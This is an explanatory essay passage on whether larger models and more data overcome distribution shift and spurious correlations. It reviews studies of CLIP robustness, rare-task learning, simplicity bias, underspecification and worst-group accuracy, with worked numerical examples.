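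They also tried the reverse, with a more varied collection of about 15 million captioned pictures. They trained a network on the images alone and then assigned categories using simple word matches in the captions. This network used no language model and performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method.

The number of images could not explain CLIP's advantage either. In earlier experiments, randomly removing training images lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. CLIP's developers had also found that model size did not affect effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause.

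A much larger collection of the same kind of photograph would therefore move a model along the line, while a more varied collection could lift it above. In practice, larger collections are often more varied, because developers who want billions of images have to take them from many places. Captions make this easier because no one has to sort the pictures into categories first. But a developer who can add only a million more images should choose ones unlike those already in the collection.

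In these experiments, the best caption-trained ImageNet network reached only 31.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so the networks were poor stand-ins for CLIP. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question and stressed that fair comparisons must control for the training data.

### What the overall trend can hide

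More recent research has weakened the evidence from the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used software to record which images each model classifies correctly and then search for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They used some models to find the subset and different ones to check it.

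In one experiment, researchers trained 1,800 networks on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal from abnormal, then tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the test X-rays, the correlation was −0.60, so networks that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset.

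A network's overall accuracy can rise while its accuracy on one group falls. Suppose an older network reads 480 of 600 X-rays correctly in one group and 200 of 400 in another, for a total of 68 percent. A newer network reads 468 and 320 correctly, which raises the total to 78.8 percent but lowers accuracy on the larger group from 80 to 78 percent.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the chest X-ray result, because the reversal also appeared in networks that were not used in the search. Image difficulty does not explain it either, since accuracy on the most frequently misclassified images had almost no correlation with ordinary accuracy. But the size of the affected subset varied a lot. In a test on sketches of objects, the researchers found a clear reversal for only 6 percent of the images. They also compared networks of many designs, none of them close to today's largest models, instead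 of one design at increasing sizes. The study shows that ordinary accuracy can be a misleading guide to dependability, but it does not show that making models larger makes them less dependable.

The tests may explain why the earlier results looked so favourable. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), most leading tests of distribution shift don't change spurious correlations in a way that would hurt a model relying on them. A model that recognises cows by the grass around them will pass a test in a new country if the cows there also stand on grass.

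Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers mislabelled some images of coloured digits, in which colour was a spurious clue. With few wrong labels, models with higher ordinary accuracy also did better under shift, but with many they did worse. In a similar experiment on satellite images, the trend stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

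### How larger models learn rare tasks

The scaling law implies that more data cannot fully replace a larger model. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters would have a loss of about 2.17 even after training on unlimited text, while one with 70 billion parameters would need only 1.4 trillion tokens to reach 1.97. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why Larger Models Learn More* what the larger model learns that the smaller one never does.

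Their answer is that tasks compete for room in the network, and rare ones lose. They began with small artificial networks and a mixture of up to 32 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task depended on several features of the input. The researchers defined the utility of a feature as

u = π × λ

where π is the task's share of the training examples and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving the task. They proved that the best possible network with room for N features keeps the N features with the highest utility.

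Suppose a common task supplies 92 percent of the examples and a rare one 8 percent, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's features then have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06. The rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.08, so a network needs room for four features before it learns anything about that task. If the developer raises the rare task's share to 24 percent, its main feature ranks second, and a network with room for only two features will learn it.

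The experiments matched the theory. Only sufficiently wide networks learned a task that made up 0.25 percent of the examples, and training for up to ten times longer did not help.

Huang and colleagues also studied how a network can learn from rare examples. A rare example moves a small network slightly towards solving the rare task, but the next updates come from common tasks that the network has not fully learned, and they undo the change. A larger network has enough room to learn the common tasks almost completely. Its small remaining errors on them produce only weak gradients, so it keeps part of what it learned from the rare example and can build on it when the next one comes.

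The researchers tested this explanation by withholding the rare task for a long period, such as 1,280 training steps, and then presenting all the missed examples at once, so the total number of rare examples stayed the same. Longer gaps harmed narrow networks far more than wide ones.

The team then trained real language models with the open OLMo design, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two invented tasks to the training text, both using 100 random words that each had a hidden value from 0 to 99. One task was to say whether the first of two words had the lower value. The other was to add the two values, starting again at 0 after 99, and give the word for the result. Each task had 10,000 possible questions, and the team kept half of them for testing. A task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples in every batch to one example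 in every ten batches.

Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the comparison task. They could answer questions that had not appeared in training, so they had learned the hidden order of the words instead of just memorising answers. The addition task was harder, and only larger models learned the general rule, and only when the task appeared often in training.

Measurements of the gradients supported the proposed mechanism. The researchers compared the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the comparison task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly 0, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and the values varied widely from batch to batch, which the researchers attributed to random collisions.

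At a fixed size, models learned a task's features faster when the task appeared more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency might teach it more efficiently than using a larger model. Doubling a task's share from 0.25 to 0.5 percent of the data need not lengthen training, while doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation for each token. But the developer must know which task matters, and every increase leaves less of the data for everything else. A larger model can learn many rare tasks that nobody has listed. Raising the frequency of chosen examples is also a form of targeted training, so this experiment supports both sides of the dispute.

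The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the tasks were artificial. Huang and colleagues say that their account only partly explains the benefits of size. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions another explanation, from a team at MIT, which links the scaling laws to how models pack more concepts into their internal representations than those representations have dimensions. Better retention can also be a disadvantage, because a larger model that learns more from a few examples of a useful task may also learn more from a few documents about making a toxin.

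### Can a larger model make up for missing data?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that most of the recent progress in AI has come from giving models more and better examples, and that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from each one. By his estimate, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. Companies also hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample solutions and marking schemes. Patel regards reinforcement learning as another way of producing data, because the model trains on whichever of its own attempts a checker accepts.

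He also points out that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect the outputs of a public model and train on them, but they can't copy its internal design that way, so he concludes that data must matter more. This evidence is indirect, since competitors can also hire each other's staff and read published research.

Patel uses the scaling law, which has separate terms for model size and data, to argue that making models larger can only reduce the data they need by a limited amount. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has an extra loss of 0.082 from its limited size and 0.075 from its limited data. An infinitely large model would have only the data term, so it could match the combined 0.157 with about 190 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of the original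 amount. Patel's own estimate is about a tenth. Either reduction is far too small to close the gap with people. However, the calculation applies the formula at an extreme, where Videau and colleagues found it least accurate.

Patel doesn't think this inefficiency will stop AI from being useful. Developers can collect examples of common office tasks, and a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. This works less well for safety, because developers have the fewest examples of the rare situations that cause accidents.

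Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, is more pessimistic about filling the gaps. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he believes that language models generalise poorly and that most economically valuable skills barely appear in their data. He thinks scale alone won't fix this, and he expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting targeted data. Much of this work is hard to grade because, even if an expert's solution is clearly good, a developer may not know whether a different approach would have been worse. Ho reports that models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol succeed at only about 30 percent of complex analyses in bioinformatics. In Roytburg's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026), an interview for Fortune, Ho says that models have improved fastest where results are easy to check, as with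 a proof or a program.

Ho has just founded a company that sells such datasets to AI developers, so he stands to profit if they believe his forecast. The uneven performance he describes fits his theory, but developers may have put less effort into bioinformatics than into programming. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher who also thinks that models are becoming more specialised, is only about 40 percent confident in that view.

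Patel and Ho doubt that a larger model can make up for examples that nobody has collected. They don't reject scale in every sense, because scale also includes the amount of training data. Experiments by Huang and colleagues are consistent with their doubt, since larger models needed fewer examples of a rare task but still needed some.

The case for scale is strongest for rare situations that appear in the data. In the Waterbirds dataset, 56 training images show a waterbird on land, and a larger network may retain more of what it learns from them. But the background also predicts the right answer in most of the training images, so a network can reduce its loss by using it. The tasks Huang and colleagues used had no misleading clue of this kind, so their results don't show whether a larger network that had learned to recognise the bird would stop relying on the background or keep using both.

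## Why do models learn patterns that nobody intended?

Because training only reduces average error, a network can learn any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not the developers intended it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares networks that rely on unintended features to Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans was responding to small, unintentional cues in his trainer's posture, but anyone who checked only his answers would have thought he could do arithmetic.

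Language models pick up unwanted behaviours and hazardous knowledge because learning them lowers the training loss. For example, a model that knows some toxicology is better at predicting the next word of a toxicology paper. Spurious correlations are more puzzling, because the model could have used the intended feature instead.

### When the background beats the car

Suppose the two classes in the earlier example, city and country cars, are equally common. The network recognizes the car imperfectly, so this intended feature indicates the right class in 90 percent of the training photographs, while the background does so in 95 percent. Within each class, the two features' errors are independent.

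The best rule weighs each feature by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

car: ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

background: ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

Each feature adds its log-odds to the class it points to, and the rule picks the class with the higher total. When the features disagree, the background has the larger log-odds, 2.94 against 2.20, so the rule gives the same answers as the background alone and scores 95 percent in training. In 1,000 training photographs the features disagree about 140 times, and the background is right in 95 of those cases.

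Learning to recognise the car still lowers the loss, because it makes the network's confidence more accurate. The network's average loss is 0.325 when it uses only the car, 0.199 when it uses only the background and 0.119 when it uses both. An engineer who looked inside the network would find that it had learned to recognise cars, even though this never changed its answers.

Now suppose that when the network is in use, the background points to the right class only half the time. The rule still follows the background and scores 50 percent, while using the car alone would have scored 90 percent. When the car and the background disagree, the network is 68 percent confident in its answer but right only 10 percent of the time.

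More photographs of the same kind do not help. In about 5 percent of samples with only 14 disagreements, the car would be right more often than the background by luck. With 1,400 disagreements this would almost never happen, so the extra data makes the network more likely to follow the background. However, Miller and colleagues found that extra images from the same source raised accuracy under many distribution shifts, perhaps because the networks became better at recognizing the intended features. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) claims that data alone, even in infinite quantity, cannot improve performance under distribution shift, which is too strong as a general rule given these results.

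A larger model may also read the car more accurately. The table shows what happens if only that accuracy changes and the background stays at 95 percent.

| Accuracy of the car feature | Log-odds | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 95% | 50% |
| 94% | 2.75 | 95% | 50% |
| 96% | 3.18 | 96% | 96% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 99% |

Scale helps here only when it makes the intended feature more predictive than the spurious one. A model that improves from 90 to 94 percent at recognising cars is no more accurate in use. Real features vary by degree instead of having only two values, so a real network would probably change more gradually.

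The intended feature must also outweigh all the spurious ones combined. Suppose the lighting, like the background, matches the label 95 percent of the time, and the two err independently. When they point to the same class, their combined log-odds are 5.89, which outweighs a car feature that is 99 percent accurate. If neither predicts the label after deployment, the model's accuracy falls to about 75 percent. The car feature would have to be more than 99.7 percent accurate to prevent this.

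Sometimes no model can detect the intended feature well enough. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and may have based that judgment on information that was not in the photograph. The ink could therefore make predictions in training more accurate than the visible skin alone would allow, but it would be missing when the network is used to help make the diagnosis.

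*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) tested networks on a task with a similar ceiling. The networks had to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit was red or green. In training, shape predicted the label 75 percent of the time, while colour predicted it about 85 percent of the time. An ordinary network scored 87.4 percent on the training images but 17.1 percent on a test set that reversed the link between colour and label. A network that saw only grey digits scored about 73 percent on both. A larger network could not have made shape a better predictor, because the labels matched shape only 75 percent of the time.

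### Networks learn easy features first

The calculation for the cars assumes that training finds the best combination of features. In practice, networks tend to learn the most easily read features first, which researchers call simplicity bias. The order matters because the gradient shrinks as the network's predictions improve. If p is the probability that the network gives to the right class, the gradient with respect to its score on that example is proportional to 1 − p. At the start of training p is about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99, the gradient is only a fiftieth as large, so a harder feature that predicts the same label gets little further training. According to Jiang and colleagues, spurious features learned early can delay the learning of intended ones and leave traces in the network even after it has learned both.

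*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows how far this can go. Each example had 50 features. A single threshold on the easiest feature separated the two classes with only 95 percent accuracy. Each of the other 49 features predicted the class perfectly, but a network had to learn six thresholds to use one, because the classes alternated in seven bands along its range.

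The researchers trained six small networks of different sizes, which scored between 94.0 and 94.9 percent on new examples. Shuffling the easy feature so that it no longer matched the labels reduced accuracy to about 50 percent, while shuffling the 49 perfect features made no difference. When the researchers removed the easy feature before training, the same kinds of network reached 100 percent without more examples. The networks were large enough and had enough data to learn the harder features, but the presence of the easy feature prevented them from doing so.

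This weakens the conclusion from the cars. A feature that is always right should outweigh any other, however many thresholds it needs, but in these networks it had no influence. Making the intended feature more predictive may therefore not be enough if a spurious feature is much easier to learn.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with images. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photo of a vehicle, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4 percent accuracy from the vehicles alone. Combining several independently trained networks did not solve the problem on their artificial data, because the networks all relied on the same easy feature.

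These datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to define a single "feature" in a natural photograph, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They give the idea a more rigorous mathematical basis, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues present the wider effect on real data as a conjecture. The choice in natural images may also be less extreme than between a feature that needs one threshold and a feature that needs six.

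Simplicity bias is often useful, because a simple rule that fits many examples is more likely to hold for new ones than a complicated rule that fits the same examples. But it can also cause problems when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can widen the performance gap between groups, even when the groups are equally common, because one is harder for the network to learn. Balancing the photographs of city and country cars might therefore still leave some difference in accuracy.

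### When the data fits several rules equally well

In the car example, the background is the better predictor in training, so every well-trained network will make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data about equally well and small, arbitrary choices determine which one the network learns.

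One of their examples is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Suppose the measured rate is 0.25 a day. Then β = 0.5 and D = 4 fit perfectly, but so do β = 0.35 and D = 10. The first pair predicts that about 15 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 36 percent. A separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious could settle which pair is right. More precise counts from the same early weeks would not help, because both pairs predict the same early growth.

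D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7 percent, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

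The copies also made different mistakes. Two of them typically disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary images, despite their similar scores. They disagreed on 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet, a test that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

Medical networks had the same problem. The researchers trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on photographs from familiar cameras. In two of the copies, confidence matched accuracy almost equally well on the familiar cameras, but how well it matched differed greatly between them on the new type. A hospital that tested both copies only on the familiar types would have had little reason to prefer either.

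Underspecification also affects unwanted behaviours. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models agreed closely with human ratings (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90), but they differed considerably in how strongly they linked occupations with men or women. In one model this link closely followed US employment statistics, while in another it was much weaker.

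Looking inside a model may not resolve the ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation system whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no men in other jobs. If one of the system's internal units responds to these doctors, a researcher cannot tell from similar sentences whether the unit detects the profession or the sex. Testing it on sentences about female doctors, or men in other jobs, would distinguish the two.

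Scale raises accuracy but doesn't necessarily remove this variation. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. Their average accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5 percent, and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. But on images with very low contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1 to 46.2 percent and the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 to 1.9 points. Because all 30 copies started from the same pretrained network, the experiment may understate how much such models can differ.

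If some copies of a model behave well under the conditions expected in use, a developer can train several copies and select the best with a test designed for those conditions. But the developer has to change the training if every copy has learned to follow the background.

### Could varied enough data break every spurious correlation?

The most direct objection is that developers can collect more varied data. *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (2022) argues that spurious correlations essentially come from imbalanced data, so a more diverse sample weakens them. This works in the car example. If a share f of the training photographs has an uninformative background, the background's accuracy falls to 95 − 45f percent. Once f exceeds one-ninth, or about 11 percent of the data, that is lower than the car's 90 percent, and the best rule follows the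 car.

Training on larger datasets may make models rely less on unintended patterns. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) identifies 322 spurious features in ImageNet and attributes them mainly to how the dataset was put together. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with many more categories, relied less on such features, but some classes, including flagpoles and bookshops, remained strongly affected.

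Including every kind of case is not enough if the informative ones are too rare. If only 1 percent of the car photographs had uninformative backgrounds, the background would still give the right answer 94.6 percent of the time, and the model would still learn to rely on it. Krueger and colleagues point out that even when the data covers every possible setting, what a model learns by minimising average error depends on how common each setting is. In their example, if all but a tiny fraction of the data comes from settings where colour predicts the label, the network will learn to use colour.

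A second reply concerns causes that the data does not record. The online post *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* makes a version of this reply with an example adapted from the remark by Krueger and colleagues. Shorts predict ice cream purchases well when it is sunny but much less well when it is not. Suppose that 90 percent of people in shorts buy ice cream on sunny days and 30 percent do so on cloudy days. A dataset records clothing and purchases but not the weather, and 80 percent of its entries for people in shorts come from sunny days. The best prediction from shorts alone is 78 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). In a cloudy week, that prediction is 48 percentage points too high.

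A billion more entries in the same proportions would still give a prediction of 78 percent. Balancing the two kinds of weather would change it to 60 percent, which is wrong for both. The relationship between shorts and ice cream depends on whether it is sunny, so no single prediction based on shorts alone can be right in both cases.

*Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance* (2017) explains that a model can estimate flu cases accurately from online activity about basketball because the basketball season roughly coincides with the flu season. Both depend on the time of year, so several more winters of data would strengthen the correlation, but the model could still miss an outbreak in summer. Adding the date to the model is one remedy, but someone must first suspect that the season is responsible.

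Unrecorded causes often leave traces, however, and a larger model might be better at using them. A photograph of people in shorts may show strong shadows, and a diary entry about ice cream may mention the heat. A model that can infer the weather from such details no longer has to treat all shorts alike. Supporters of scale can also argue that one explanation involving the sun accounts for more of the data than separate rules about clothing and food, so a model trained to predict everything should eventually find it. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) accepts that enough examples would solve some problems of this kind, but leaves open how many are enough. No number would be enough for the spreadsheet of clothes and purchases, because nothing in it distinguishes a sunny day from a cloudy one.

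## Do larger models rely less on spurious correlations?

A larger network might recognise the car better and depend less on the background. Or it might depend on the background as much as before and memorise the training photographs where the background is misleading. Studies comparing models of different sizes have had conflicting results, partly because researchers trained the models in different ways.

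### Memorising the exceptions

The best-known evidence against scale comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They found that enlarging networks already much larger than necessary to classify every training image correctly could raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on rare groups.

Their explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the network to memorise the fewest examples. In the earlier car example, the background gives the right answer in 95 percent of the training photographs and the car feature in 90 percent. Out of 1,000 photographs, a network that relies on the background has 50 exceptions to memorise, while one that relies on the car has 100. A large network can memorise either set and reach perfect training accuracy, but relying on the background requires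 less memorising. Memorising those 50 photographs doesn't help the network classify a new photograph of a country car in a city.

A common remedy is to give the rare photographs more weight in the loss, in this case 19 times as much. A network too small to memorise them then has to learn to recognise the car. A large network can memorise them, which brings their loss close to zero, so multiplying it by 19 has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues found that this remedy failed in very large networks, but that discarding examples from the common groups worked. If a developer keeps all 50 rare photographs and only 50 of the others, a network that relies on the background must memorise 50 of the 100, while one that relies on the car must memorise only about 10. The drawback is that the developer discards 900 photographs.

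Larger size may be harmful only with this kind of weighting. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) report in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that worst-group accuracy fell with size in networks trained with extra weight on rare groups. With ordinary training, it was poor at every size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) describes the finding the same way.

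### What changes with pretraining and balanced classes

Pham and colleagues varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, using ordinary training. Some networks started from random weights and others from pretrained ones. The tests included Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, the earlier dataset of sentence pairs that may contradict each other.

Greater size did not reduce worst-group accuracy in any of these comparisons. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18 percent less worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Networks that started from random values did not improve with size. One possible reason is that pretraining teaches a larger network to recognise birds well, before it encounters the misleading backgrounds, but the team left the cause to future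 work.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit also depends on how developers balance the classes. CelebA has 5.71 non-blond portraits for every blond one. Developers can correct this imbalance by showing the network each blond portrait more often (upsampling), making each one count for more in the loss (upweighting), or discarding portraits from the larger class (subsetting). All three need only the class labels, which developers already have, not labels for the groups within each class.

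Upsampling and upweighting at first improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but with further training it collapsed to no better than without balancing. The researchers think the networks memorised the few blond men, whose portraits appeared repeatedly during training. Stopping training early appeared to reduce the problem. Worst-group accuracy collapsed in the same way on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of religion, race or sex are a misleading sign of toxicity.

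Subsetting worked well on CelebA because it kept every blond man. It hurt results on Waterbirds because cutting the larger class, landbirds, to the size of the smaller one discarded about 70 percent of the landbirds, including many of the scarce ones photographed over water. A mixture of the two methods, which discards some of the larger class and upsamples the rest, gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1 percent) and CivilComments (77.6 percent).

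With a class-balancing method suited to the dataset, larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 percentage points among models that could fit all their training examples, and up to 40 points among models that could not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, increasing model size either made no difference or reduced worst-group accuracy. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the Pham team's experiments, this time balancing the classes. Size then helped considerably more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but larger networks still had no advantage.

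These results favour scale combined with some selection of the training data. But they come from models with at most 101 million parameters, each of which learned a single narrow task.

### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports a broader test of 194 publicly available models that, like CLIP, match pictures with text. The models belong to 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets range from 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

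The researchers tested every model "zero-shot", meaning without further training for the task. The model compares a picture with several descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a jeep car", and the closest match determines its answer. There were three tests:

- ImageNet measured ordinary accuracy at recognising 1,000 kinds of object.
- CelebA measured worst-group accuracy at telling blond from other hair, with the person's sex as the only spurious feature.
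- UrbanCars measured worst-group accuracy at telling city cars from country cars, with two spurious features. Its creators pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which made eight groups.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between several properties of the models and their results. This measure compares two rankings of the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

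| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models usually did better on ImageNet, but the link between size and performance on UrbanCars was too weak to distinguish from chance. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Three models scored between 83.0 and 85.0 percent on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 31.2, 73.6 and 86.4 percent. Of the three, the model with the highest ImageNet score was the one with 73.6 percent on UrbanCars.

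The last row of the table covers how finely a model divides an image. Many of these models split images into square patches, and smaller patches or a higher resolution mean more patches per image. In seven comparisons where only the patch size differed, increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels reduced worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points. Larger patches may make it harder to separate the car from its surroundings.

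A correlation across 194 models cannot isolate the effect of size, because larger models are often also trained on better data and use smaller image patches. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared every pair of models within 11 sets whose members differed only in size, 26 pairs in all. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, with an average gain of 2.6 points. On CelebA it did worse in 16 pairs, with an average loss of 0.6 points. On UrbanCars the average loss was 4.2 points, but the larger model did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and equally well in one.

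The next table gives some of the UrbanCars results. Each row lists models from smallest to largest.

| Model family and training data | Image width in pixels | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 256 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | 46.1, 52.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | 76.8, 31.2 |

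Accuracy often rises or falls by 20 points or more from one size to the next. In the last two rows, the larger model is 5.9 points better at the lower resolution and 45.6 points worse at the higher one. The average loss comes from only two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, where the larger model did 14.9 points worse on average across nine pairs. In the other 17 pairs, it did 1.5 points better on average. The 26 pairs also share models, since they involve only 29 in total. The comparison is good evidence that increasing size doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that it generally does harm.

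On the UrbanCars pictures, model size was less correlated with accuracy when the second object conflicted with the car. The correlation was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. Larger models therefore lost most of their advantage on the hardest pictures, where both conflicted, though they were not consistently worse. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 across all four types of picture.

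This result depends partly on how the descriptions are worded. When the researchers used the 80 standard ImageNet phrasings instead, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still far below the 0.68 on ImageNet. UrbanCars is also an artificial dataset, and models with more than 3.6 billion parameters might behave differently.

### More data or better data?

Data is part of scale, so the correlation of 0.41 between dataset size and UrbanCars accuracy partly supports scaling. But results from CommonPool, an unfiltered collection of captioned web images that comes in four sizes, suggest a limit. The table shows the average results of the models trained on each size.

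| Images in CommonPool | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Both scores rose as the number of training images grew to a billion. With nearly thirteen times as many images, the ImageNet score was about 21 points higher, but the UrbanCars score was no higher. The models behind these averages may differ in other ways, so the table does not prove that the extra images did nothing for UrbanCars. The result is consistent with the finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training images, not their number.

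Sarridis and colleagues attribute more of the difference to curation, or choosing images and captions for quality or balance. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1 percent. The researchers say curation alone explains this gap.

That claim is too strong, because the two averages cover different models. DFNDR-2B also went through dataset reinforcement. DFN-2B, a curated dataset without that step, averaged 62.8 percent, which reduces the lead over CommonCrawl-2.5B to about 9 points. Other comparisons show no benefit from curation. The filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B tied at 62.0 percent, and the curated MetaCLIP2-2.5B averaged only 49.7 percent.

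Filtering can still matter a lot for a different spurious correlation. On CelebA, DataComp-1B scored 81.1 percent and CommonPool-1B scored 52.7 percent. Selecting images whose captions describe them well might help a model learn about hair colour without helping it separate cars from their usual surroundings. A developer who wants to break a particular correlation would therefore have to test whether a filter affects it.

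### Shortcuts in everyday pictures

Researchers built spurious correlations into UrbanCars and Waterbirds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for correlations that already mislead general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. For example, a model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine.

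The researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each one, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 points or more. This left 124 questions, each about a different correlation.

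None of the 15 models tested did as well as random guessing, which would score 40.7 percent. The best closed model scored 37.1 percent, two open models scored 37.9 percent, and GPT-4o scored only 15.3 percent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 percent. The low scores are partly due to the researchers choosing questions that one model had answered incorrectly, since similar models get many of the same questions wrong.

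The test includes two pairs of open models, each from a single family. Llama 3.2 scored 31.5 percent with 90 billion parameters and 37.9 percent with 11 billion, although the larger model did better on ordinary questions. Qwen 2.5 scored 37.9 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.9 percent with 7 billion. These differences of eight and five questions are too small to show a reliable effect of size in either direction.

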